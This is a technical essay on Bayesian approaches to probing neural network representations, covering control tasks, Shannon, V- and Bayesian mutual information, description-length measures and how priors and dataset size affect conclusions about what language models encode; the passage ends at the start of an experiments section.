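# Bayesian probing: how priors and posterior uncertainty change conclusions about what neural representations encode

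## What a probe measures, and what a single fitted probe leaves out

A neural network turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers), layer by layer. In a language model, each layer holds one vector, the representation r, for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property t of the input from r alone, while the network that produced r stays frozen. Researchers usually fit one probe and report its score. Bayesian probing instead keeps a probability distribution over many possible probes, which changes some familiar conclusions about what networks encode.

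Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on, has long been the standard test case. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love cheese", so a probe given only the vector for "love" can label both correctly only if the vector carries some information about the neighbouring words. A researcher runs sentences that linguists have tagged by hand through the network, stores the vectors, fits a probe on most of the pairs (r, t) and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the accuracy is high, the researcher concludes that the representation encodes part of speech.

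The same inference is common in current work on much larger models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports on probes trained to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 language models. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of 67 datasets in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) bases part of its answer on the test accuracy of one logistic-regression probe per layer.

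In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take high probe accuracy to show that a property is decodable from the activations. They warn that later layers may never use the property, and that only interventions on the network can settle whether they do. Bayesian methods can help assess decodability, which is less clear than it looks, but they don't address whether the network uses the property.

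### Information in bits

Accuracy counts right and wrong answers. Information theory also counts how confident the answers were, and its basic unit is surprise: an event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Entropy is the average surprise of the label before anyone looks at the representation:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Sixteen equally common tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) reports 3.61 bits for English text with 16 tags. The entropy is lower because some tags are more common than others.

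A probe outputs probabilities q(t | r), which may differ from the true ones. Its cross-entropy is its average surprise at the labels that actually occur:

H_q(T | R) = −E[log₂ q(t | r)]

Mutual information is the drop in entropy that r brings to someone who knows the true distribution:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The true distribution is unknown, but a probe's cross-entropy can never be lower than H(T | R). It exceeds H(T | R) by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. So H(T) − H_q(T | R) is a lower bound on the mutual information, provided the cross-entropy is measured on enough fresh data. For English, Pimentel and colleagues trained probes on the multilingual version of BERT, a 2018 language model, and got a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors therefore carry at least about 3.38 of the 3.61 bits in H(T).

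If the goal is to estimate mutual information, a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended using the strongest probe available, although many researchers had a reason for preferring simple ones.

### Random networks, random labels and a theorem

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared the two contextual layers of ELMo, another 2018 language model, with a network called Proj0. Proj0 takes ELMo's vectors for isolated words and mixes them across the sentence with random, untrained weights, so it has learned nothing about how context affects a word. Probes predicted part of speech almost as well from Proj0 as from ELMo's trained layers, and Zhang and Bowman (2018) had already found the same for similar untrained networks.

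A control task tests how much of a probe's score could come from memorisation. It keeps the sentences and tag set of the real task but assigns each word type a random tag, which stays the same in every context. "Love", for example, might be tagged as a preposition everywhere. No rule of language predicts these tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise the word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The results below, in percent and percentage points, are for a linear probe and for a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

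| Representation | Linear: real tags | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real tags | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained mixing) | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the MLP, the untrained network scores above ELMo's second layer. On the first layer, the MLP gets 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones, so its success on the real tags is weak evidence that the vectors have any linguistic organisation. The linear probe gets 97.2% and 71.2%. With the linear probe, the ranking of the layers also depends on the measure, since the first layer is 0.6 points higher than the second on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity, which they say is easier to read off the first layer, closer to the input, and is often enough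 to predict the tag.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a more recent case of the same problem, in which linear probes on Pythia-160m predicted the location of places from their names. When the word embeddings were kept and everything above them was randomised, a probe on the last layer still explained about 38% of the variance. Probes on the trained layers did only slightly better than probes on the randomised ones.

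Several fixes restored a visible difference. Zhang and Bowman cut the number of labels the probe could learn from. Hewitt and Liang shrank the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which left real accuracy at 97.2% and lowered control accuracy to 80.6%. With dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe (it randomly switches off units during training), control accuracy instead rose slightly, to 93.4%. In each case the researcher decides which probes are plausible or how many labels a probe may see, which acts much like an unstated prior, and then reports the score as if it were a property of the representation.

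Control tasks have their own trouble. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses them, to catch a probe that has merely learned that "walk" is a verb. But Pimentel and colleagues objected that learning which tags go with which words is part of knowing a language, so a criterion that penalises memory penalises some of what it sets out to find. There is also a question of what control accuracy measures. In principle it isolates the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially when the same probes moved to a random model, so the representation contributes too. Figures in Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point the same way: one MLP design solved the control task at 96.3% on ELMo's input layer, 91.9% on the next and 89.4% on the top one. On the input layer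 it did better with random tags than with real ones, where it reached 93.7%. (Every occurrence of a word has the same vector there, which suits a task that ignores context.)

The most difficult result for probing is a short proof by Pimentel and colleagues that, under a mild assumption, a representation holds exactly as much information about a property as the sentence it came from.

1. Let S be the sentence and R = f(S) the vectors the network computes from it. The function f is deterministic, so the same sentence always gives the same vectors.
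2. The data-processing inequality states that applying a function to a variable cannot add information about anything else. Hence I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
3. Suppose no two sentences produce the same vectors. Then f has an inverse on the vectors it can produce, and f⁻¹(R) = S.
4. The inverse is a function too, so the inequality applies again: I(T; S) = I(T; f⁻¹(R)) ≤ I(T; R).
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give I(T; R) = I(T; S).

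None of these steps requires the network to be trained. They hold for a network with random weights just as they do for BERT, so on this view the good scores of random networks are unsurprising. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that with a perfect probe, we would learn about the language but nothing about the representation.

The argument depends on step 3. In 2020 the support for it was informal: sentences are countable and the space of vectors is continuous, so a collision, where two sentences get exactly the same vector, would be very unlikely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. For any two different prompts, the weights that would make their final vectors coincide form a set of measure zero. Random initialisation avoids this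 set with probability one, and finitely many steps of gradient descent do not lead into it. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models.

The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads text in both directions. It also needs a small correction before it applies to tagging, because the vector at a given position in a decoder-only model depends only on the words up to that position and can hold at most the information in that prefix. If the clue to a word's part of speech comes later in the sentence, that word's vector does not contain it.

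So the hidden states of both trained and untrained networks contain the information. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out, exactly one input is correct for the given vectors, and the remaining difficulty is computing it efficiently. Researchers who ask whether a layer encodes part of speech presumably want to know how easily that property can be extracted.

A probe's estimate of information partly reflects how hard the probe is to learn, as Pimentel and colleagues' measurements show. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT cannot hold less information about the tags being predicted, because anyone with BERT's vector could recover the word and look up its fastText vector. In the experiment, BERT came out ahead in five of eleven languages and level or behind in the other six. For Turkish, the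 estimated cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, a gain of −0.13 bits, although the true gain cannot be negative. They had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data, so carelessness does not explain the result. With 37,769 training tokens, the BERT probe ended up further from the true distribution than the fastText probe did.

### Limiting the observer

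One response is to change the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of prediction rules that an observer is able to use, for instance all linear classifiers. The family must contain rules that ignore the input, so that the observer can always decline to use r. The V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy any rule in the family achieves, and V-information is the reduction that r makes possible:

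H_V(T | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[r](t)]

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

V-information is the information that the best predictor in a permitted family V can extract from r. If V contains every possible function, V-information reduces to mutual information. With linear predictors and Gaussian noise, it is proportional to the R² of regression. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives a much more complex example of V, the family of predictors obtainable by fine-tuning a particular large language model.

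The data-processing inequality fails for V-information, which Xu and colleagues consider an advantage. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. But for a reader without the computing power to break the code, the encrypted message has almost no V-information, and decrypting it increases the V-information. A language model can similarly increase the V-information available to a linear probe by putting information that was implicit in word order into a form that a linear rule can extract. The theorem of the previous pages therefore no longer implies that every representation is equally informative.

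V-information still describes an observer with unlimited labels. Xu and colleagues bound the error of estimating it from N examples, which typically shrinks like 1/√N and grows with the richness of the family, but the quantity being estimated does not depend on N. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, list three features of Shannon's theory that conflict with experience in machine learning: seeing more data adds no information, extra inputs never hurt, and processing never helps. V-information fixes only the last. It treats a linear rule that a probe could find from a hundred labels the same as one that needs a hundred thousand. Under V-information, a deficit like BERT's in Turkish could arise only if the permitted rules suited fastText's vectors better, not because 37,769 training tokens were too few to find a good rule. V-information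 also treats every rule in the family as equally available and excludes every rule outside it. Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian mutual information includes both the prior and the dataset in its definition.

### From one probe to a distribution

Ordinary training gives a probe one setting of its parameters w, called a point estimate. Many other settings may fit the labels nearly as well, but the point estimate does not show how many do, or how much their predictions for new words differ. The Bayesian treatment keeps all the settings and gives each a weight.

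The prior p(w) is the distribution over parameters before any labels arrive. Given the dataset D of N labelled representations, Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w) is the probability that a probe with parameters w gives to the observed labels. The denominator p(D), the evidence, averages that probability over the prior. It has no role in fitting one probe and becomes useful for comparing representations. To predict the label of a new word, one averages the predictions of all probes by their posterior weight, which gives the posterior predictive:

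p(t | r, D) = ∫ p(t | r, w) p(w | D) dw

The MAP estimate (for maximum a posteriori) keeps only the most probable w and discards the rest of the posterior.

For most probes these integrals need approximation. A linear probe with Gaussian noise is the exception, and Rasmussen and Williams, in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, work it out in full. Code the label as a number, say +1 for a noun and −1 for anything else, and assume

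t = rᵀw + ε, with ε ~ N(0, s²) and w ~ N(0, v²I)

so that s² is the variance of the noise in the labels and v² the prior variance of each weight. Stack the representations as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a column **t**. The prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions. It is Gaussian, with covariance and mean

Σ = (XᵀX/s² + I/v²)⁻¹

m = Σ Xᵀ**t** / s²

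and the predictive distribution for a new r is Gaussian with mean rᵀm and variance rᵀΣr + s².

Anyone who has trained a probe with weight decay has already used this prior. The negative logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

Σₙ (tₙ − rₙᵀw)² / 2s² + wᵀw / 2v²

Multiplying by s² changes nothing about where the minimum lies and gives

½ Σₙ (tₙ − rₙᵀw)² + ½ λ wᵀw, with λ = s²/v²

which is least squares with a weight-decay penalty of strength λ. TU Delft's *Linear Basis Function Models*, an online textbook chapter, makes the same identification. Strong weight decay is a narrow prior around zero. Switching it off, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, amounts to an infinitely wide one, which is hardly neutral: it treats enormous weights as no less plausible than small ones. (Software that averages the loss over N examples, where the formula has a sum, needs λ/N for the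 same prior.)

A point estimate omits how uncertain each weight is, as a small example shows. Suppose representations have two coordinates, s² = v² = 1, and a researcher has labelled two nouns at (1, 0) and two other words at (−1, 0). Then XᵀX has 4 and 0 on its diagonal, the posterior mean is (0.8, 0), and the posterior variances of the two weights are 0.2 and 1. The second weight keeps its prior variance because all four words are at zero on that coordinate. If the researcher adds 1,000 words at (0, 1), half of them nouns, the posterior mean stays at (0.8, 0), but the variance of the second weight falls to 1/1001.

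Ordinary training with weight decay returns the same probe both times, and for a new word at (0, 1) that probe predicts 0, halfway between noun and not-noun. But in one case the researcher has no idea whether the second coordinate encodes part of speech, while in the other there is good evidence that it carries no part-of-speech information a linear rule could use. Only in the latter case would it be fair to report "not encoded". Having no evidence about some directions is common in practice, because representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and N labelled words can provide information about at most N directions.

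The predictive variance separates two kinds of uncertainty. The term rᵀΣr is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few labels and shrinks as more are added. The remaining term, s², is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels themselves, so more labels don't reduce it. This simple model captures both only crudely, because Σ depends on where the labelled representations lie but not on their labels, and s² is the same for every input. The model's average prediction also equals the MAP prediction, so a researcher who looks only at that average sees no difference from ordinary weight decay. For classifiers that output probabilities, the average and MAP predictions generally differ.

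### Whose uncertainty?

The uncertainty discussed so far is the researcher's uncertainty about the relation between r and t. A language model's uncertainty is something different, either the chance that its answer is wrong or the spread of its probabilities over possible answers. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people use linear probes to study both.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear layer that predicts from a model's hidden state whether the model will answer a question correctly. The layer is an ordinary point-estimate probe, with the model's uncertainty as the property t instead of part of speech. A posterior over the layer's weights would express a separate uncertainty, about the probe's weights. With 50,000 labelled questions, that posterior might be narrow around a prediction of 50%, which would be strong evidence that the model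 is uncertain. A probe fitted to only 20 questions might predict 95% but have a posterior so wide that the prediction supports very little.

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) uses conjugate Bayesian linear models like those above, but to measure the network's uncertainty. It fits regressions that predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's, with one set fitted on questions the model answered correctly and another on questions it got wrong. It then uses how well each set accounts for the activations on a new question to predict whether the answer is right. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than an incorrect one. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.650 with the model's own top probability and 0.829 with the Bayesian features added. Adding the raw activations instead, with no Bayesian regressions,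 also gave 0.829. The activations evidently held information about the model's errors that its stated probabilities did not. On this model, the posteriors improved the prediction almost no more than the raw activations did, and the AUROC does not measure how sure we should be that the activations encode correctness.

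## Bayesian mutual information: definition, properties and a worked example

Bayesian mutual information is Pimentel and Cotterell's measure of how much a representation improves the predictions of an observer who has a particular prior and set of labels. It can be negative, and processing the input can increase it. As the number of labels grows, it approaches either mutual information or V-information.

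### Two predictions and their difference

A Bayesian agent, in Pimentel and Cotterell's sense, is a family of probability distributions with parameters w, together with a prior over w. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the agent's. After N labelled examples the agent has two beliefs about the label: the posterior predictive q(t | r, D), and a counterpart that does without the representation:

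q(t | D) = ∫ q(t | w) q(w | D) dw

For q(t | D), Pimentel and Cotterell's agent counts the tags in D and adds one to each count. With 16 tags and 84 labelled words, 30 of them nouns, it gives the next word a probability of 31/100 of being a noun. For q(t | r, D) it uses a probe. Each belief has a cross-entropy, and Bayesian mutual information is the difference:

H_q(T | D) = −Σ p(t) log₂ q(t | D)

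H_q(T | R, D) = −E[log₂ q(t | r, D)]

I_q(R → T | D) = H_q(T | D) − H_q(T | R, D)

The surprise is computed from the agent's probabilities, but both averages are over the true distribution of words and labels. Averaging the surprise under each belief over new labelled words therefore gives an estimate of the corresponding term.

A cross-entropy is an entropy plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the definition also gives

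I_q(R → T | D) = I(R; T) − K(T | R) + K(T)

where K(T | R) is the average divergence of the agent's predictions from the true p(t | r), and K(T) is the divergence of its tag frequencies from the true ones. The agent gets the true mutual information, minus a penalty for what it has wrong about the relation between r and t. The last term has a plus sign because an agent with a poor idea of the tag frequencies has more to gain from seeing r.

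Pimentel and Cotterell choose priors under which, before the agent sees any labels, it makes the same predictions with and without r, so its Bayesian mutual information starts at zero.

### An example with four classes

Suppose the label and the input are independent, and each takes one of four equally likely values. The agent has seen no data, but its prior favours labels that match the input. Without the input, it has one pseudo-count (an imaginary earlier observation) for each class and predicts 1/4 for each. With the input, it adds one more pseudo-count to the matching class, making five in total, so it predicts 2/5 for the matching class and 1/5 for each of the others.

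| Outcome | Surprise | Agent's probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label matches input | log₂(5/2) = 1.322 bits | 2/5 | 1/4 |
| Label is one of the other three | log₂ 5 = 2.322 bits | 3/5 | 3/4 |

The true entropy of the label is log₂ 4 = 2 bits with or without the input, so the true mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0.

Belief mutual information takes the average under the agent's own probabilities:

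2 − (2/5 × 1.322 + 3/5 × 2.322) = 2 − 1.922 = +0.078 bits

Bayesian mutual information takes it under the true ones:

2 − (1/4 × 1.322 + 3/4 × 2.322) = 2 − 2.072 = −0.072 bits

The two results differ by 0.15 bits because the agent expects a match 40% of the time, but matches occur only 25% of the time, and a match is one bit less surprising than a mismatch.

The negative value means the agent would predict better without the input. V-information cannot be negative, because its observer can always ignore the input. A Bayesian agent has to learn from data that an input is useless. If this agent then counts 96 labels, 24 from each class, and keeps its extra pseudo-count, it predicts 26/101 for a match and 25/101 for each other class. Its loss from using the input falls to 0.0002 bits.

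### Lindley's measure and belief mutual information

The idea of measuring information relative to a prior goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley, whose work Pimentel and Cotterell name as their main inspiration. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's theory to measure how much an experiment adds to what an agent already knows about some parameters. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, write this as the expected drop in the entropy of the parameters from prior to posterior, with the expectation taken over the agent's own predictions of the data.

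This averaging makes Lindley's measure an ordinary mutual information between parameters and data under the agent's own model. It is symmetric and never negative, although a particular dataset can leave the agent less certain than before. It also obeys a data-processing inequality, so if observations are independent given the parameters, the data cannot be more informative about the next observation than about the parameters.

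This is a sensible way to plan an experiment, since there are no results yet to average over. The same is true of active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) shows that BALD, a popular rule for making that choice, maximises Lindley's quantity. Pimentel and Cotterell accept that belief mutual information may be the best approximation when the true labels are unavailable. Probing researchers have those labels, so they don't need to rely on the agent's own estimate of how well it is doing.

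Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the entropy of an agent's predictions is its best estimate, measured by expected squared error, of the cross-entropy it will incur. In the four-class example, the agent therefore expects to gain +0.078 bits from the input, but its actual gain is −0.072 bits.

Such estimates can be poor. Bickford Smith and colleagues used models simple enough for exact inference and compared BALD's score with how much the entropy of the model's predictions would eventually fall. The errors were large when the model had seen few data points, because it simulated future data badly, and shrank as the number grew towards 1,000. Bayesian mutual information also differs most from the older measures on small datasets, so belief mutual information would be a risky substitute there.

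### What the theorems require

Shannon's mutual information is the same in both directions. For an agent, the two directions are averages of different ratios (leaving out D for brevity):

I_q(R → T) = E[log₂ q(t | r) / q(t)]

I_q(T → R) = E[log₂ q(r | t) / q(r)]

If the agent's beliefs obey Bayes' rule, the two ratios are equal for every pair (r, t), and so are the averages. Conversely, if the averages are equal for every true distribution, they are equal when all the true probability is on a single pair. Each average is then the logarithm of one ratio, so the two ratios must be equal for every pair. Pimentel and Cotterell conclude that the measure is symmetric for all true distributions if and only if the agent obeys Bayes' rule.

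An ordinary probe defines no probability distribution over r, so the reverse quantity does not exist until someone trains a second model to predict vectors from labels. Two models trained separately will rarely be consistent with each other under Bayes' rule. *Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023), which applied the measure to neural networks for molecules, lists symmetry as one of its properties without mentioning that symmetry requires this consistency.

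The data-processing inequality fails for Bayesian mutual information because processing the input can reduce what the agent has to learn. In Pimentel and Cotterell's proof, the input is a count from a Poisson distribution whose mean the agent does not know, and the label depends on how far the count is from the mean. Subtracting the true mean is reversible, so it leaves the true mutual information unchanged. But an agent that receives the centred count can predict the label as well as possible without knowing the mean.

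The same thing happens with single bits. Let r be a fair random bit, and let the label be either a copy of r or its opposite. The true rule is "opposite", but the agent gives each rule a probability of 1/2. Before the agent sees any labels, r does not help it predict them, so the Bayesian mutual information is 0. Now suppose someone who knows the rule flips r and gives the agent the result, and the agent knows that this bit equals the label. The agent then predicts every label with certainty, so the Bayesian mutual information is 1 bit. The true mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. A single labelled example would also have raised the Bayesian mutual information to 1 bit, by revealing the rule.

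In both cases the agent knows in advance how the processed input relates to the label. A probe normally doesn't, but processing can still help it. In the linear example of the previous section, four labelled words at +1 and −1 on the first coordinate gave a prediction of 0.8 for a new noun, where +1 means noun. If all the vectors are ten times smaller, the same prior and labels give a weight of 0.38 and a prediction of 0.04. Small vectors need large weights to give the same predictions, and the prior makes large weights improbable. Multiplying the small vectors by ten restores the prediction to 0.8, although it adds no information in Shannon's sense. Processing can also hurt, as dividing the original vectors by ten does.

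Bayesian mutual information is usually no larger than the true mutual information. By the formula with K(T) and K(T | R), it can be larger only if K(T) exceeds K(T | R), meaning that the agent is further off about tag frequencies than about the relation between r and t. Pimentel and Cotterell rule this out by assuming that the agent's own estimate of the tag frequencies, q(t | D), is at least as close to the true frequencies as the estimate obtained by averaging its predictions with the representation over all words. By a standard inequality, the divergence of that average from the true frequencies is at most K(T | R). K(T) is then also at most K(T | R), so Bayesian mutual information cannot exceed the true mutual information.

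The assumption fails if the four-class example is reversed, so that the agent predicts 2/5 for one class without the input and 1/4 for every class with it. The Bayesian mutual information is then +0.072 bits because the baseline is bad, even though the input is still unrelated to the label. Pimentel and Cotterell expect the assumption to hold in practice when there are few tags and the baseline is a smoothed count.

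The limit of Bayesian mutual information as N grows depends on whether the probe family contains the true distribution. If some setting of w gives exactly that distribution, the posterior narrows to that setting under the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which include a continuous and positive prior density around it. Both divergences then vanish, and Bayesian mutual information converges to I(R; T). If w can take only finitely many values, the true one only needs positive prior probability. In probes with hidden layers, swapping two hidden units changes w but not the predictions, so there is no unique true setting and the theorem's conditions are not strictly met, although the predictions can still converge.

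If no parameter setting of the probe gives the true distribution, the posterior concentrates, as data accumulate, on the setting whose distribution has the smallest divergence from it, provided that setting is unique and some further conditions hold. Bayesian mutual information then converges to V-information, where V contains every distribution the prior allows. The limit depends on which distributions the prior allows, not on how much weight it gives each one. For example, suppose a representation has two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label records whether they differ. Bayesian mutual information then converges to 0 bits for a linear probe and 1 bit for a sufficiently flexible one.

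If the representations preserve the whole sentence, as the invertibility argument requires, the limit for a flexible probe is the same for all of them. Pimentel and Cotterell are therefore interested in how fast the value rises.

### What the agent still has to learn

If the agent's model family contains the true distribution, with parameters w*, the gap between the agent's cross-entropy and the true entropy has a useful interpretation.

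1. The cross-entropy is H_q(T | D) = H(T) + K(T), where K(T) = Σ p(t) log₂ [p(t) / q(t | D)].
2. Since w* gives the true distribution, p(t) = q(t | w*).
3. By Bayes' rule, seeing one more label t multiplies the posterior weight of w* by q(w* | t, D) / q(w* | D) = q(t | w*) / q(t | D).
4. Therefore K(T) = Σ p(t) log₂ [q(w* | t, D) / q(w* | D)].

The agent's surprise thus has two parts: H(T), the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true distribution, and K(T), which measures how strongly the next label is expected to shift the agent towards the true parameters. Including r in the same steps splits H_q(T | R, D) into H(T | R) and K(T | R).

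For example, suppose that either 3/4 or 1/4 of all words are nouns. The agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, and the true share is 3/4. The agent then predicts "noun" with probability 1/2, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit. The true entropy is 0.811 bits, which leaves a gap of 0.189 bits. This gap also equals the average change, after one observed word, in the log₂ probability that the agent gives the true hypothesis. A noun raises that probability from 1/2 to 3/4, a factor of 1.5, and any other word lowers it to 1/4, a factor of 0.5. The average change is therefore 3/4 × log₂ 1.5 + 1/4 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.189 bits.

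Averaging K(T) over values of w* drawn from the prior would give Lindley's measure again. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) describes that average as a property of the whole experiment, not of any one posterior. A probing study has one true distribution, and K(T) depends on how well the prior fits it.

If the family does not contain the true distribution, part of the gap is the divergence between that distribution and the closest member of the family, and adding more labels cannot remove this part.

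### Description length and surplus description length

The same decomposition connects Bayesian mutual information to online description length and surplus description length. Suppose the labels arrive one at a time and the agent predicts each from its representation and the labelled examples before it. The agent's total surprise is the online description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) subtract the part that no learner could avoid and call the remainder surplus description length. If the representation has lost nothing relevant to the label, the unavoidable part is H(T | R) per label, and the surplus is the sum of the agent's K(T | R) values as it learns.

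By step 4, each term in this sum is the expected logarithm of the factor by which a new label multiplies the weight of w*. The factors multiply along the sequence, so the total surplus after N labels is the average of

log₂ [q(w* | D) / q(w*)]

This helps settle whether the surplus is bounded, as Whitney and colleagues describe it, or goes to infinity, as Pimentel and Cotterell argue. It is bounded for an agent with finitely many hypotheses. In the noun example, the weight on w* starts at 1/2 and can never exceed 1, so the total surplus approaches 1 bit. With continuous parameters, q(w* | D) is a density that grows without limit as the posterior narrows, so the surplus does too, growing roughly like (k/2) log₂ N for k well-behaved parameters.

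The version that Whitney and colleagues recommend avoids the problem by replacing the entropy with a tolerance ε chosen by the researcher. If L(n) is the expected loss after n examples, it is

Σ max(0, L(n) − ε)

Once the loss stays below ε, the sum stops growing, so it is finite. A simpler variant, ε sample complexity, is the smallest n at which the loss reaches ε.

| Measure | Limit as N grows, truth in the family | Limit as N grows, truth outside the family |
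|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mutual information | I(R; T) | V-information |
| Description length | Grows by about H(T \| R) bits per label | Grows by about H_V(T \| R) bits per label |
| Surplus over the true entropy | Finite for finitely many hypotheses, otherwise grows like log N | Grows in proportion to N |
| Surplus over a tolerance ε | Finite if ε is above H(T \| R) | Finite if ε is above H_V(T \| R) |

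Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure partly because it has a finite limit. This limit makes a single value easier to interpret, since the value lies on a scale that ends at the true mutual information. The limit matters less for comparing representations, because two description lengths at the same N are comparable even if both would grow without bound as N increases. A description length also adds up the whole course of learning, whereas Bayesian mutual information at a given N describes only the point the agent has reached.

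### Does it measure the representation?

Bayesian mutual information depends on the prior and the dataset as well as the representation, so its value does not reflect the representation alone. Because the baseline H_q(T | D) is the same for every representation of the same words, ranking representations by Bayesian mutual information is the same as ranking them by the held-out loss of probes trained on D. Whitney and colleagues had already criticised scores of this kind in 2020, arguing that they measure a property of a dataset of a given size and that the ranking can change with that size.

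Their example uses a string of d random bits. The label is the parity (odd or even) of a fixed but unknown selection of the bits. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time and the agent knows this, it gives 0.53 bits of information about the label from the start. An agent using the raw string starts with the same prior probability for every selection of bits. Each labelled string gives it one linear equation about the selection. After k independent equations, the agent can predict the label of a new string only if that string is a combination of those it has seen, which has probability 2^(k−d). The Bayesian mutual information is therefore 2^(k−d) bits. With d = 20, this is 0.001 bits after 10 independent examples, 0.5 after 19 and 1 after 20, so the noisy copy is more informative until the agent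 has seen the 20th.

The ranking of real representations can also change with the number of training examples. Whitney and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo. With 461 examples, the loss was 0.75 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) on the input layer and 0.87 on the top layer. With 474,838 examples, it was 0.17 on the input layer and 0.09 on the top layer. With a loss tolerance, ε, of 0.1 nats, their measures gave only lower bounds at 461 examples, correctly indicating that there were too few to rank the layers. The middle layer reached this loss after 237,967 examples and the top layer only with all 474,838, while the input layer never reached it. But the researcher has to choose ε, and a different choice could change the ranking.

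Pimentel and Cotterell reply that the measure is meant to depend on the dataset. Most earlier work had defined ease of extraction by the probe's size or complexity, but they regard restrictions such as allowing only linear probes as arbitrary. They propose to define it by how much an agent can extract when all its knowledge about part of speech comes from these N labels. They also compute the value at many dataset sizes, so a change in ranking becomes part of the result. In the parity example, the full curve shows both that the noisy copy is easier to use and that the raw string contains more information.

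I think this answers the objection about dataset size but not the one about the agent. Each curve still depends on the choice of prior, and requiring the agent to start at zero does not settle that choice. For a linear probe, every Gaussian prior centred on zero meets the requirement, whatever its width. In the example with shrunken vectors, a wider prior would have removed most of the difference between the two scales. The value also depends on which N words are in D, but averaging over several samples of the same size deals with that.

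Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) address the dependence on the agent in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*. They object that probing results are "inextricably bound to the choice of probe", and they use model evidence to select the best probe and prior for each representation. This keeps an unsuitable probe from putting a representation at a disadvantage, although the researcher still chooses the candidate probes and priors.

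Akhondzadeh and colleagues adapted Pimentel and Cotterell's approach to molecules, using linear probes and, like them, a MAP estimate instead of the full posterior. One network, GIN, did surprisingly well with 100 and 1,000 labelled molecules and then levelled off, while the others continued to improve. A score at a single dataset size would not have shown this. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the probing dataset and its size, but consider this less important when every network gets the same dataset. Sharing a dataset makes the comparison fair at each size, but the ranking can still change with size.

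In later work, *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) group the limited-data approach with other measures of how easily information can be extracted, and point out that none of them addresses how the network uses that information. They propose giving the probe the same form as a component of the network, and they return to V-information to measure what that component could extract. A probe shaped like one of BERT's attention heads, which combine information from different words, recovered 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the syntactic structure of English sentences. BERT's own trained heads did not produce weights that closely resembled syntax trees, so it remained open whether BERT uses this information. A limit on the number of labels has no obvious role in this question, because an attention head learns during the network's own training and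 not from the researcher's labelled examples.

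## Learning curves: how much a probe can extract from a given number of labels

To see how quickly information becomes available to a probe, Pimentel and Cotterell computed Bayesian mutual information at many dataset sizes, from one labelled example to a whole treebank (a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure). Representations that look alike when labels are plentiful have different curves. Some of the values are negative when there are very few labels, though this may be partly due to how they fitted the probes.

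### The experiments

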